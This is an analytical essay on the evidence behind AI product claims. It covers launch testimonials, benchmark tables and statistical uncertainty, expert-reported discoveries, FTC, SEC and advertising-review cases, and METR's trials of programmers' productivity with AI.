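Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Opus 5.5* (September 2026) puts anecdotes and measurements in the same paragraph. One unnamed tester moved 680,000 lines of code to a new system in less than a day, a job that would supposedly have taken a team weeks. Another had several Claude models build a game from a single prompt and gave Opus 5.5 the highest score for graphics and polish. Between these stories, Anthropic reports its own test, in which Opus 5.5 succeeded in 39 of 40 attempts to reduce the loading times of every page in a web app.

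The result of 39 out of 40 is the most informative of the three because it includes the failure. From that result alone, the true success rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 87% to almost 100% (a 95% confidence interval). But Anthropic describes the task as work on "a web app", and if all 40 attempts used the same one, the result shows that Opus 5.5 is reliable on that app but is much weaker evidence about others. For the migration, readers learn the number of lines but not how many errors engineers later found in them, and they cannot ask because the tester is anonymous.

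OpenAI took another approach when it launched GPT-6 Astra that month. It quoted, among others, Greg Kamradt of the ARC Prize Foundation, which runs a well-known series of reasoning benchmarks. OpenAI quotes him as saying that Astra beat a human baseline for efficiency on 96% of the levels in ARC-AGI-3, which tests how well a model can explore and learn unfamiliar environments. This testimonial reports a result on a public benchmark, vouched for by the benchmark's maker, and is much easier to check than a customer's impression of quality.

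OpenAI also used its own staff as evidence. In November, the company announced that many employees use GPT-6.2 Sol, the cheaper of its two new models, by default, according to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol, Claiming Frontier Performance at Lower Cost* (2026). Employees know the products well, so it would be a bad sign if they avoided them. But "many" could mean a tenth of the staff or nearly all of them, and OpenAI employees are hardly choosing freely among every company's models.

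An executive's impressions are even weaker evidence. At the September launch, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, told reporters he personally believed the company had reached artificial general intelligence (AGI), according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026). He left users to decide whether GPT-6 Astra met the definition. People define AGI in such different ways that no test could show his belief was wrong.

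Google often shows what people have made with its models. Releasebot's *Gemini Updates & Release Notes* reproduces a Google notice inviting readers to see what 14 builders created with Gemini 4 models, including a glowing 3D Earth, physics simulations and small playable games. A playable game is better evidence than written praise because people can test whether it works, but playing it doesn't reveal how many prompts it took, how much code the builder rewrote or how many other builders gave up.

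#### Ties between customer and seller

All these formats leave out some of the connections between the speaker and the company. Developers disclose early access more readily than any other connection. In its post on Opus 4.7, for instance, Anthropic introduces the praise as "strong feedback from our early-access testers".

Investment is harder for readers to spot because it doesn't show in the job title of the person quoted. Mario Rodriguez of GitHub, who praised Fable 5, had also praised Claude Opus 4.5 in November 2025, telling reporters that it "surpasses internal coding benchmarks while cutting token usage in half", according to VentureBeat. (Tokens are the small pieces of text that models process and customers pay for.) A few days before Opus 4.5 launched, GitHub's owner, Microsoft, had announced that it would invest up to $5 billion in Anthropic.

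The connection may not have affected what Rodriguez said. Microsoft also owns a large part of OpenAI, and GitHub sells access to several companies' models, so GitHub has a financial interest in more than one AI company's success. The FTC's test for material connections depends largely on what the audience already knows. Many software buyers know that Microsoft owns GitHub, but fewer probably keep track of who has invested in which AI company.

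There is also some doubt about who writes the quotations. *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka* (Mowshowitz, 2026), a review of Claude Fable 5.2, described the launch testimonials as "still AI-written", though more substantial than earlier ones. Readers could not easily confirm this from the text. A testimonial is not fake if the customer tested the model and then used AI to phrase an honest opinion. But when testimonials are polished and similarly worded, readers lose one of the few clues to how enthusiastic each customer was.

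### The tables beside the quotations

Customer quotations almost never show a rival doing better, but the table of 14 benchmarks on Anthropic's product page for Fable 5.2 does. Google's Gemini 4 Carbon beats Fable 5.2 on AutomationBench, a test of business workflows, by 53.9% to 51.4%. Anthropic's cheaper model, Opus 5.5, also scores slightly higher than Fable 5.2 on one of two measures of knowledge work.

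The table also shows how often the model fails. On the Remote Labor Index, which gives AI systems real freelance projects, Anthropic reports a score of 41.3% for Fable 5.2, up from its predecessor's 17.9%. A customer whose project succeeded could describe it accurately, but someone who read only that account would not learn that the model still fails at most of the projects in the test.

But developers choose which test results to publish, and comparisons are often incomplete. In Anthropic's table, Gemini 4 Carbon has no score on seven of the 14 benchmarks, and three of the benchmarks have no score for any rival company's model. Some of these gaps are unavoidable because a company can't always run a competitor's model under the same conditions.

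Small differences between models can also be due to chance. Anthropic's *Claude Opus 5.5* reports a standard error of 3.5 to 5 percentage points for each model on Terminal-Bench-Science, a test of scientific research tasks. The standard error measures how much a score would typically vary if the test were repeated. The difference between two such scores has a standard error of roughly 5 to 7 points if the errors are independent.

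That matters for the boldest claims of November 2026. On the 9th, Anthropic advertised Fable 5.2 as setting a new bar in the sciences. It had scored 74.6% on this benchmark, compared with 68.1% for GPT-6 Astra. Eight days later, OpenAI said it believed GPT-6.2 Astra was the best model in the world for scientists, partly because it scored 9 points higher than GPT-6 Astra on the same test. That would put the new model at about 77%.

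The gap between the two companies' best public models was therefore about 2.5 points, or half a standard error at most. The uncertainty may be somewhat smaller, because the models attempted the same tasks. Even so, a scientist choosing between them would learn very little from the difference. OpenAI also cited a record on a second science benchmark, so its case did not depend on this result alone.

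In July 2024, Chan's *Can You Trust An AI Press Release?* examined launch posts. OpenAI's post on GPT-4o reported a score of 88.7% on MMLU, a set of about 16,000 multiple-choice questions. GPT-4o had reasoned step by step before answering, but the models it was compared with had not. When it used the same method as the others, it scored 87.2%, and its lead over Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus shrank from 1.9 points to 0.4. OpenAI mentioned GPT-4o's method in a caption but did not make clear that the other models had used a different one.

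Anthropic had made a similar comparison in its post on Claude 3 Opus, using scores that OpenAI had published for the original GPT-4 a year earlier. By then OpenAI was selling an improved version, and Chan found that it did better than Claude on more than half of the benchmarks with results for both. Chan thought such exaggeration was not necessarily deliberate, because it is hard to keep up with competitors' models.

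Practice has since improved in some ways. For Opus 5.5, Anthropic compared its test set-up with public leaderboards by running an older model, Opus 5, on both. The scores were 52.3% and 51.8% on one benchmark and 29.0% and 30.0% on another, so the set-up does not seem to favour Anthropic's models. The automation company Zapier, which had early access, ran one of the other tests itself and counted a task as failed whenever Anthropic's safeguards stopped the model, which lowered the score.

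Technical reports can also contain mistakes, but readers can see the corrections. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5 listed several two days after it was published. Some charts had the wrong model's name, and the text had given the wrong effort setting for Fable 5's best result on one benchmark. Quotations in launch posts have no such list, so if a customer changes their mind a month later, readers will probably never know.

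### When the witness is an expert

Developers increasingly point to specific discoveries, usually described by scientists or mathematicians. When it launched Fable 5.2, Anthropic reported that the model had solved two open problems in the physics of black holes and designed three working electronic devices from scratch. Such cases can be extremely impressive, but they are at the edge of what anyone knows, so few readers can judge whether a result is correct, new or important.

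In October 2025, Kevin Weil, then a vice-president at OpenAI, mistakenly wrote on X that GPT-5 had found solutions to ten previously unsolved Erdős problems and made progress on 11 others. The Hungarian mathematician Paul Erdős left more than a thousand problems, and Thomas Bloom, a mathematician at the University of Manchester, keeps a website that records which are still open.

Bloom called this "a dramatic misrepresentation." GPT-5 had found published papers that already contained the solutions. "Open" on the website meant only that Bloom did not know of a solution. Weil deleted the post.

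Mark Sellke and Mehtaab Sawhney, who did the work, had run thousands of queries to search the literature, and their announcement described the problems as "listed as open". Colleagues introduced the error when they passed the result on to a wider audience. The same thing happened with bolt.new's bug, though much more was at stake here. Experts on Erdős's problems caught the error within hours, partly because the claim was specific enough to check, unlike a statement that GPT-5 was transforming mathematics, which nobody could have refuted.

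The mathematician Terence Tao, of the University of California, Los Angeles, asked developers to report failed attempts along with successful ones. Suppose each attempt at a problem costs $1,000 in computing and one in five succeeds. Each solution then costs $5,000 on average, but if developers report only the successful attempt, readers will think that a solution costs $1,000 and that the method usually works.

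*Semi-Autonomous Mathematics Discovery with Gemini* (2026), a paper by Feng and colleagues at Google DeepMind, describes using an AI system on 700 Erdős problems that Bloom's website listed as open. Of 200 answers that experts could grade, 137 were fundamentally wrong. Another 50 were technically correct but didn't answer the question Erdős had meant to ask, often because the website's wording left a loophole. Of the remaining 13, eight were for problems already solved in the literature, and five seemed to be new.

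Because the study also reported the other figures, readers could see that the system had found something new for fewer than 1% of the problems it tried, and that most of its answers were wrong. An announcement of only the five new solutions to Erdős problems would have been true but would have left this out. Models have improved enormously since that study, so its success rate is out of date, but its method of reporting still applies.

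In February 2026, a group of mathematicians chose ten questions from their own research for a project called *First Proof*. They had not yet published the answers, so an AI could not find them in old papers. Because the mathematicians chose the questions, a company could not pick ones that suited its model. OpenAI initially thought that at least six of its answers were probably right, then accepted that one of those was probably wrong.

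#### One proof is enough for one claim

The strongest expert case so far came on November 20, 2026, when Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that Alpöge had found with Claude (Understanding AI, *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*, 2026). The hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers, was probably the most famous open problem in mathematics. The proof was 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step. The next day, after several independent checks, the Lean and Mathlib communities certified it as correct (*Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis*, 2026). Michael Rubinstein, a mathematician outside Anthropic, also confirmed the result with computer checks (*Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, 2026).

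This case avoids nearly every weakness of a testimonial. Alpöge works for the company that benefits, but the checking program's result doesn't depend on who wrote the proof. Nor does it matter that Anthropic would naturally publicise its greatest success, because a single verified proof is enough to settle a claim that an AI has helped to prove the Riemann hypothesis.

The proof does not show how often Claude succeeds at problems of this kind, because it would be just as valid whether Anthropic had tried one famous problem or 500. A mathematician deciding whether to spend a month with Claude on a different conjecture would also need to know about the failures.

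Lean also cannot show how much of the achievement was Claude's. Mowshowitz's *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) quotes Alpöge, who guided the approach, as saying that "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line". This account is credible because it comes from the person who knows best, but it is still a self-report. To learn how well other people would do with the same model, Anthropic would have to give it to mathematicians of varying ability and count the results.

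Few fields outside mathematics have anything like Lean, a program that checks proofs. If Watson for Oncology had recommended an unusual treatment and the patient had recovered, no program could have confirmed that the treatment caused the recovery.

### What anecdotes do better

The best argument for anecdotes is that somebody has to notice an ability before anyone can build a test for it. With the false claim set aside, Sellke and Sawhney's work showed, for example, that GPT-5 could find solutions in obscure papers that a specialist had missed for years. This ability was very useful to mathematicians, and the standard mathematics benchmarks, which test problem solving, would not have revealed it.

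Experienced users also notice qualities that are difficult to score. Chan found in 2024 that Claude 3 Opus was better than GPT-4 for coding help and creative writing, although the improved GPT-4 had higher scores on many benchmarks. Mowshowitz preferred Opus 5.5 to the newer and more expensive Fable 5.2 for editing. Such comments are especially valuable because they go against the seller's interest in promoting its latest model. The writer Ethan Mollick, whom Mowshowitz cites, tested Fable 5.2 by asking it to start a profitable business and to do original academic research. Both tasks are too open-ended for most benchmarks, but readers can judge the model's output for themselves.

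A good anecdote also contains details that a score leaves out. A buyer who learns that Opus 4.6 scored 90.2% on a legal benchmark still doesn't know what working with it is like. Lafferty's account of the code translation describes the task and how the model approached it and checked the result. An engineer with a similar task can use this to judge whether the model is worth trying.

Finally, a buyer can question a named customer. A bank considering Claude could call Stripe and ask how many migrations failed, how long the repairs took and whether Stripe got a discount. Companies routinely make such calls before large purchases, and a frank conversation may be more useful than any published table. Consumers can rarely do this, and neither they nor companies can question a tester who isn't named.

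These advantages are greatest when the anecdote leads to a test. Chan advised readers to keep a set of problems from their own work that current models cannot solve, and to try each new model on it. Ten or twenty problems is a small sample, but the buyer chooses them and sees every failure. The method works well for judging usefulness but poorly for judging safety, because rare failures would almost never appear in so few trials.

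## Regulators and advertising bodies judge AI claims, 2024 to 2026

In September 2024 the FTC announced Operation AI Comply, a group of cases against companies that had exaggerated what their AI could do or used AI to deceive people. The agency could already ask companies what evidence they had for their claims under its 1972 Pfizer decision, so it did not need a new law.

DoNotPay, the best known of these companies, sold subscriptions to what it called "the world's first robot lawyer." According to the FTC's complaint, DoNotPay had never tested whether its chatbot's work was as good as a human lawyer's, and had not hired lawyers to check it. The company could have run a fair and relatively simple test by giving the same legal problems to the chatbot and to several lawyers, then asking other lawyers to grade the documents without knowing who wrote them. Customers' satisfaction could not replace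 such a test, because someone whose parking fine was dropped after they sent the chatbot's letter could not tell whether a lawyer would have done better, or whether any letter would have worked.

DoNotPay settled for $193,000. It also agreed to warn people who subscribed between 2021 and 2023 about its service's limits, and to stop comparing the service to a professional without evidence.

Workado advertised that its AI Content Detector was 98% accurate at telling whether a person or an AI had written a text. The FTC alleged that independent testing found it only 53% accurate on general-purpose writing, barely better than chance. Workado had offered the tool for all kinds of text, but the model behind it was trained to classify only academic writing.

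If the errors of Workado's detector fell equally on human and AI writing, a teacher who ran 100 student-written essays through it would have seen 47 wrongly flagged as AI-written, rather than the two implied by the advertised figure. The order became final in August 2025. It required no payment from Workado, but the company had to have reliable evidence for any future claim about accuracy.

accessiBe sold accessWidget, an AI tool that it said could make any website meet the main international guidelines on accessibility for people with disabilities. The FTC alleged that the tool often failed on basic page elements such as menus, headings and images, and that accessiBe had presented paid articles and reviews as independent opinions. Website owners might have had trouble discovering either problem, since a sighted owner may never notice that a blind visitor's software can't read a menu. accessiBe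 agreed to pay $1 million.

Two other cases concerned claims that a product was free of some fault. IntelliVision advertised its facial recognition software as having no gender or racial bias, a claim it could have supported only by comparing error rates across large groups of people. The FTC said the company lacked the evidence. Evolv sold schools security scanners that it claimed could detect weapons while ignoring harmless items. In 2022 one of its scanners missed a seven-inch knife, which a student then used to stab another. Thousands of mornings without incident at other schools would not have shown how well the scanners worked, because on most of them there was probably no weapon to find.

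### Products that did not work as described, or at all

Air AI sold software that it said could hold phone conversations and replace a company's staff. In August 2025 the FTC sued it over those claims and its promises about how much buyers could earn by reselling the software. According to the complaint, some buyers lost as much as $250,000. An earnings claim is a claim about what buyers typically earn, so a few buyers who had made money would not have been enough to support it.

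Cox Media Group and two marketing firms told small businesses that an AI service called "Active Listening" could pick up conversations through people's smart devices and use them to target advertisements, and that those people had consented. *Wiley Consumer Protection Download (September 15, 2026)* (2026), a law firm's newsletter, reports the FTC's allegation that the service did not listen to conversations but used email lists resold by data brokers, including data that brokers had collected without consent. Tech Jack Solutions' *FTC Proposes $930,000 Settlement for 'Active Listening' AI That Never Existed* identifies the other firms as MindSift and 1010 Digital Works. The three agreed to pay about $930,000 in total, and the FTC made the orders final in August 2026.

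The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which protects investors, has brought similar cases over "AI washing", or exaggerating a company's use of AI. In March 2024 two investment advisers, Delphia and Global Predictions, agreed to pay a combined $400,000 over claims about AI that the SEC called false. In January 2025 the SEC settled with Presto Automation, which had said its voice system removed the need for people to take drive-through orders. According to the SEC, most orders still needed human help. A diner could have sincerely praised the AI without knowing that a person had taken the order.

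### A hallucination rate in Texas hospitals

Pieces Technologies sold software that summarised patients' conditions and drafted notes for doctors, and at least four large Texas hospitals used it. Language models sometimes produce statements that are false or that their source material does not support, which developers call hallucinations. Pieces advertised a "severe hallucination rate" of less than 0.001%, or one in 100,000.

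In September 2024 the Texas attorney general, Ken Paxton, announced a settlement with the company Pieces after an investigation concluded that its advertised figures were probably inaccurate. Pieces denied wrongdoing and paid no fine. It agreed that when it advertised such figures, it would either explain what they meant and how it had calculated them or have an independent auditor assess the product.

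These terms were sensible, because "one in 100,000" means little until a reader knows what the company counted as a hallucination and what it divided by. Consider an invented example in which a hospital's software writes 10,000 patient summaries, each with 20 factual statements. Reviewers find 500 false statements, spread across 400 summaries, and classify 100 of them as serious. Doctors had already corrected 98 of the serious ones before finishing the patients' records, so two got through. The company could accurately report any of these rates:

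| What the company counts | Calculation | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| Summaries with at least one false statement | 400 ÷ 10,000 | 4% |
| False statements, as a share of all statements | 500 ÷ 200,000 | 0.25% |
| Serious false statements, as a share of all statements | 100 ÷ 200,000 | 0.05% |
| Serious false statements that doctors missed, as a share of all statements | 2 ÷ 200,000 | 0.001% |

The first rate is 4,000 times the last, though the software and its mistakes are the same. Pieces may have calculated its figure differently, but a hospital that saw only "0.001%" could not have known which method the company used.

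The first row is probably the most useful to a doctor, since it shows how often a summary needs correcting. It also gives some idea of the risk to a patient. If errors are independent, someone with ten summaries during a hospital stay has about a one-in-three chance that at least one contains a false statement (1 − 0.96^10 ≈ 0.34). The last row mostly measures how carefully doctors check the summaries. If they read "0.001%" and check less closely, more errors will get through and the rate will rise.

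Showing that an error rate is very low also takes a lot of evidence. Even if reviewers find no serious errors, they need to check about 300,000 independent outputs to be 95% confident that the true rate is below one in 100,000. At a minute each, that is 5,000 hours of work. A company could check the outputs with software, but then the result would depend on how many errors the software misses.

### Microsoft Copilot and the users who felt more productive

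The American advertising industry has also judged AI claims through the National Advertising Division (NAD), which it set up in 1971. The NAD reviews national advertising in response to complaints or on its own initiative. Companies take part voluntarily, and the NAD cannot fine them, but it can refer those that refuse to cooperate to the FTC.

The National Advertising Division opened an inquiry into Microsoft 365 Copilot, an AI assistant for Word, Excel and other office programs, as part of its routine monitoring. Its decision, *Microsoft 365 Copilot* (2025), covers claims about what Copilot could do, how easily it worked across programs, and how much time and money it saved.

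Microsoft argued that its customers were mostly corporate technology buyers who typically spent about nine months in talks with its sales staff and could ask questions. The NAD answered that business managers without technical training also read the claims on Microsoft's public website, and that later sales talks cannot correct a misleading advertisement that led a customer to begin them. This reasoning would apply equally to a launch post that refers readers to a system card.

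#### Two claims about what Copilot could do

Microsoft said on the website that Copilot could summarise "large amounts of data" and draft new text from a user's files. The NAD thought readers would take this to mean there were no important limits on the files. Copilot had limits, including 80,000 words for summaries and 3,000 for rewriting, but Microsoft disclosed them only on support pages that the claims did not link to.

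Microsoft won this point anyway because it had records of what users did. Very few had complained about the limits, and in a typical working week very few requests had failed or returned incomplete responses because a file was too big. The NAD concluded that the limits did not affect how people used the product. But these records leave out people who learned about the limits and stopped trying to use long files, so the true effect may have been larger.

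Microsoft claimed that Copilot worked "seamlessly across all your data." It used the name Copilot both for the assistants inside its office programs and for Business Chat, which could produce only text. Someone who asked Business Chat for a presentation had to copy the answer into PowerPoint by hand. The National Advertising Division (NAD) recommended that Microsoft clearly disclose such limits.

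#### The productivity survey

Microsoft also advertised that 67% of users "say they are more productive" after six weeks with Copilot, rising to 70% at ten weeks and 75% beyond that. The figures came from a survey in which 885 people who used Copilot at work rated their agreement with statements about its benefits on a five-point scale, from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree".

The percentages were accurate, and the word "say" showed that they were self-reported. Microsoft added that people must perceive a benefit before they will use a tool and gain from it. The National Advertising Division (NAD) was not persuaded. Respondents knew that Copilot was supposed to make them more productive, which could have influenced their answers, and the precise percentages and numbers of weeks made the claim sound like a measurement of output. The NAD found that the survey showed "a perception of productivity"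 and recommended that Microsoft drop the claim or disclose its basis.

That reading was right. A manager deciding whether to buy Copilot wants to know whether employees will get more done, and is unlikely to care about the percentages unless they help answer that. Microsoft's argument shows at most that a tool must seem beneficial to its users before it can bring a real benefit. It does not show that a tool that seems beneficial is, since a person can enjoy a tool, use it every day and finish no more work.

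The rise from 67% to 75% has another possible explanation, which the NAD did not discuss. The survey compared people who had used Copilot for different lengths of time, and those who disliked it may have stopped using it. If 67 of 100 initial users feel more productive and 11 of the other 33 stop using Copilot, a later survey of the remaining 89 will find that 75% feel more productive (67 ÷ 89), even though nobody has changed their mind.

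The remedy was weaker than the reasoning, since Microsoft could keep the claim if it disclosed that the figures came from a survey of users' perceptions. In the FTC's experiments with claims about dietary supplements and diets, many readers were still misled after seeing a disclaimer, and a note about a survey might not work any better.

During the inquiry Microsoft permanently withdrew five other claims, so the NAD never ruled on them. These included claims that users completed everyday tasks 29% faster and wrote first drafts 43% faster, and that companies could expect a return of 112% to 457% over three years. Another was "Daily Time Saved: 420 hours," which works out to about 25 minutes per employee at a company of 1,000 but only two and a half minutes at a company of 10,000.

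Microsoft said it disagreed with some of the NAD's conclusions about its wording but would follow the recommendations.

### An implied promise of accuracy

In these cases the regulator or the NAD asked whether the evidence supported particular statements about a product. On July 1, 2026, the FTC proposed a much broader theory in its *Policy Statement Concerning the Suppression of Accuracy in Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026). As Inside Privacy's *FTC Seeks Comment on Proposed Policy Statement Addressing AI Accuracy* (2026) points out, most of the agency's earlier AI work dealt with claims about capabilities. The new statement is about whether developers secretly design their models to pursue goals that users would not expect.

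The proposal originated in a December 2025 executive order in which President Trump told the FTC to explain how federal law applies when states require AI companies to change truthful outputs. Moriarty (2026), in *The FTC Statement on AI Bias Lacks Conviction*, notes that the order set a 90-day deadline, which the agency missed by more than three months. Both sitting commissioners voted to publish the proposal.

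PPC Land's *FTC move could force Colorado to rewrite new AI bias law* (2026) reports that the FTC's statement begins its argument with advertising, citing Anthropic's description of Claude as "safe, accurate, and secure", similar language from OpenAI, and xAI's promotion of Grok as a "truth-seeking AI companion." The FTC infers from such material that developers have promised, explicitly or implicitly, that their systems aim for the best output that technology and resources allow.

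The FTC argues that consumers therefore reasonably expect a model to try to answer accurately, and that they rely on it for advice on matters like money and relationships. If a developer secretly trains the model to put another goal first, the FTC says, the developer's advertising is likely to mislead them. Its example is a company that trains a model to alter its answers to factual questions to correct what the company sees as "historical injustices".

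A developer could avoid liability by disclosing the other goal. The disclosure would have to be prominent and persistent enough to change what users expect, so a line in the terms of service would not be enough. The developer's motive would not matter, and complying with a state law would be no excuse. The FTC argues that federal law overrides any state law that requires companies to deceive their customers, and its main example is Colorado's law on AI discrimination.

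Arnold & Porter's *FTC's Proposed Policy Statement on AI Accuracy* (2026) explains that the FTC treats ordinary hallucinations differently. A false answer caused by the technology's limits would not break the law, but a company could break it by misrepresenting how often such answers occur. Applying the law to those misrepresentations fits the existing rule on evidence and would cover a claim like the one Pieces made.

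#### What do people think they have been promised?

Sayyed (2026) makes the most detailed legal criticism in *Comment of Bilal Sayyed on the Federal Trade Commission's Proposed Policy Statement*. He supports several parts of the proposal, including its treatment of disclaimers, and agrees that people deserve to know if a system pursues goals very different from those they expect. But he thinks the FTC assumes the central promise was made without showing that anyone made it.

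Some of the advertising is so vague that it looks like puffery. The statement quotes "Meet your thinking partner" and "Like an expert in your pocket", both hard to prove false. When an implied claim is not clear from an advertisement itself, the FTC's policy is that it needs outside evidence, such as a consumer survey, that reasonable people take that claim from the advertisement.

The proposal cites a figure from a Forbes column on how rarely people check an AI's answers. PPC Land reports that more than 90% of users do not check, while Sayyed writes that people accept answers without checking more than 90% of the time. These claims differ because the first is a share of users and the second is a share of answers. Either way, Sayyed argues, the figure may show that people rely on AI, but not what they believe about its training. They might expect a model to balance accuracy with safety, the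 law and good manners, and the FTC itself accepts that systems often pursue several goals at once.

He also found that the FTC's main support for the idea that developers secretly distort facts was a single news report about one employee's remarks. The FTC has told advertisers for decades not to rely on anecdotes, so it should have had stronger evidence.

*Comments of Public Knowledge, Fight for the Future, and the Electronic Frontier* (2026), by three advocacy groups including the Electronic Frontier Foundation, notes that the FTC cites no survey, study or complaint data on consumer expectations, even though the FTC's own document reminds companies that they must substantiate their claims. It also points out that "truth-seeking" and "safe, accurate, and secure" are different promises, which companies use to compete.

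The critics are right about the evidence, and the FTC could easily have filled the gap with an experiment like its 2003 one on testimonials. It could have shown one group of people the real advertising for a chatbot and another group a plain description of it, then asked both what they thought the company had promised about its accuracy and goals.

The theory would be much stronger if it were narrower. If a company advertised a chatbot as giving impartial financial advice while secretly training it to favour funds that paid commission, few people would doubt that it had deceived its customers. The promise and the hidden goal would both be specific, and the FTC could prove each from documents.

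#### Who decides what is accurate?

Another dispute is whether "accuracy" has a clear meaning for a whole model. It does for a program that reads medical scans, because doctors can eventually find out which patients had the disease. Public Knowledge, Fight for the Future and EFF argue that a chatbot is more like a search engine. Its individual statements can be true or false, but a request for marriage advice has no single correct answer. Developers also have to make choices when they train a model to hold a conversation, so the FTC has no neutral version to compare it with.

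The groups believe those choices are a form of editing, which the First Amendment protects. They compare the policy to one under which a federal agency would decide whether a newspaper that promises the truth has an undisclosed ideology. Techdirt's *The FTC's National Nanny Returns* (2026) reports that in 2004 the FTC refused to challenge Fox News over the slogan "Fair and Balanced", because it would have had to judge the news itself. The group TechFreedom likewise argues that nobody can objectively verify a promise of fairness and balance.

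This objection is strong for political and moral questions and weaker for factual ones. A court can decide whether a model gave the wrong boiling point for a chemical, and the First Amendment gives little protection to a company that lies about its own product. But most of the FTC's examples concern contested political questions.

Sayyed adds that the examples are one-sided. A developer that secretly promotes "equity" could be liable, while the proposal exempts some refusals and limits imposed for cybersecurity, even though these also stop users from getting what they ask for. People probably expect a chatbot to refuse to help with a cyberattack and do not expect it to alter history, but the FTC has not tested this belief about consumers either.

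Disclosure may not solve the problem either. Techdirt describes Truthly, a chatbot with an openly Catholic worldview that is also marketed with the claim that it "tells you the truth." A user could read both statements and still not know what to expect, so the FTC might find the disclosure inadequate.

Groups that often disagree opposed the plan. The free-market R Street Institute shares the administration's concern about a patchwork of state laws, and its *R Street Comment on FTC "Policy Statement Addressing AI Accuracy"* (2026) reports that more than 1,800 AI bills are pending across the country. But the institute does not want the FTC to engage in "algorithmic speech policing". The libertarian Cato Institute also criticised the state laws and urged the agency to show restraint. The Consumer Federation of America (2026), which strongly supports FTC action against companies that deceive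 people about AI products, asked the agency to withdraw the whole proposal.

The public comment period closed on July 31, 2026. At the end of August the official record still listed the document as a proposal with no effective date, and the FTC does not appear to have adopted a final version since. Even a final policy statement would not bind the courts, so the FTC would still have to bring a case against a particular company and prove deception under section 5.

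### Few cases against leading developers

The proposal quotes advertising by OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI but does not accuse them of breaking the law. None of the companies in the FTC cases described above builds a leading general-purpose model. Most were small businesses making claims that were easy to test, and several had little or no evidence for them. A case about Claude or ChatGPT would be harder because their developers publish extensive evidence, and the dispute would be over whether it supports their claims.

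The advertising industry's own review system has reached larger companies. Besides its Copilot decision, the National Advertising Division (NAD) issued one on Google's Gemini in September 2024, writing that even sophisticated developers need accurate information about AI. But Katten's *NAD Signals Increased Scrutiny of AI Advertising Claims* found only one decision from 2025 that directly examined both the technical evidence behind an "AI-powered" claim and what the advertising conveyed. The NAD also tends to close its review of claims that a company withdraws. As a result, nobody ruled on whether Copilot users worked 29% faster, and other companies learned nothing about what evidence such a figure needs.

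The FTC's settlements are similarly limited. They bind the company that signs them, but no judge decides whether the allegations were true. The agency can also reverse itself. In December 2025, under new leadership, it cancelled a 2024 order against Rytr, whose AI writing tool could produce detailed customer reviews from very little information. PPC Land reports that the 2026 proposal cites the cancellation as evidence that the agency is careful not to burden innovation.

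State attorneys general have since sued OpenAI over how it presented ChatGPT's safety, so courts may eventually have to judge a leading developer's claims. The cases so far provide little guidance on customer testimonials. The closest is the accessiBe case, in which the FTC objected that the company had hidden its payments to reviewers. The FTC did not have to decide what business readers infer when a named customer truthfully describes an unusually good result at a model's launch.

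## Users' reports and measured benefits, 2025 to 2026

Microsoft's survey of Copilot users recorded how productive people felt, which may differ from how much work they did. A 2025 trial compared the two for a group of experienced programmers and found that AI had slowed them down, though they believed it had made them faster.

### Programmers who felt faster

METR (Model Evaluation & Threat Research), an organisation that tests what AI systems can do, ran the trial. It recruited 16 programmers from large open-source projects, whose code anyone can read and help to improve. They had worked on their projects for an average of five years (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025, *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*).

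Each programmer listed real jobs that their project needed, such as fixing a bug, and forecast how long each would take with and without AI. A simulated coin flip decided whether the programmer could use AI for each job. When AI was allowed, they could use any tool, or none. Most used the code editor Cursor with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet. They completed 246 jobs, which took about two hours each, and METR paid them $150 an hour.

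Before starting, the programmers expected AI to cut the time a job took by 24%. Afterwards they thought it had cut the time by 20%, but jobs had actually taken 19% longer with AI than without it. Outside experts also predicted savings, with economists forecasting 39% and machine-learning specialists 38%.

The 19% figure also relied on self-reports, but the programmers only had to record how long they had worked. To estimate how much time AI had saved, they had to imagine doing the same job without it, since nobody did any job both with and without AI.

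With only 16 programmers, the size of the slowdown is uncertain, with a confidence interval of 2% to 39%. The gap between the programmers' belief and the measured result is better established, because even a 2% slowdown is far from a 20% saving.

The programmers were also unusual. They knew their code very well, their projects had strict standards, and only 44% had used Cursor before. Becker and colleagues cautioned that AI could still be useful in other settings. Earlier experiments with artificial tasks had found time savings of 21% and 56%, although participants in the experiment that found 56% only had to build a very basic web server.

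One participant raised another objection in *I was one of the developers in the @METR_Evals study*. They had held back jobs that seemed too important or daunting to risk doing without AI, and large, open-ended ones that were hard to describe neatly. AI might have helped most with those jobs. The participant also thought that newer models needed much less guidance, and that it would be a mistake to still cite the result three months later.

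### When people refuse to work without AI

METR started a second experiment in August 2025 with 10 of the original programmers and 47 new ones, who together submitted more than 800 tasks. METR (2026) reported in February that the returning programmers took 18% less time with AI, with a confidence interval from 38% less to 9% more. The new programmers took 4% less time, with an interval from 15% less to 9% more.

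These results suggest that AI had become more helpful, but METR called them "only very weak evidence" of how much. More programmers now refused to take part because they did not want to do half their work without AI. METR had also cut the pay to $50 an hour, which probably made recruitment harder. Of those who took part, between 30% and 50% said they had not submitted some jobs because they did not want to do them without AI. One avoided submitting jobs that would take two hours with AI but 20 without it. Another finished none of the jobs that the coin flip assigned to be done without AI.

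Suppose a programmer has ten jobs, each of which takes ten hours by hand. AI halves the time for four of them and makes no difference to the other six, so it reduces the total from 100 hours to 80, a saving of 20%. If the programmer keeps two of the four jobs that AI speeds up out of the trial, the measured saving falls to 12.5%, and if they keep out all four, it falls to zero.

METR's trial lost many of the people keenest on AI, the kind a launch post would quote, so METR thought its estimates of AI's benefits were probably too low.

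The refusals are also evidence, because people turned down paid work to avoid giving up their AI tools. But they don't show that the tools saved time, since someone might prefer AI because it makes work less tedious. One programmer compared working without AI to crossing a city on foot after getting used to Uber.

Newer tools also made time harder to measure. Programmers could start an AI agent on one task and do something else while it worked, so they no longer knew how many hours to record for each. METR concluded from conversations with participants that AI probably saved them more time in early 2026 than a year earlier. It planned to try shorter experiments with higher pay, and others in which everyone gets the same tasks.

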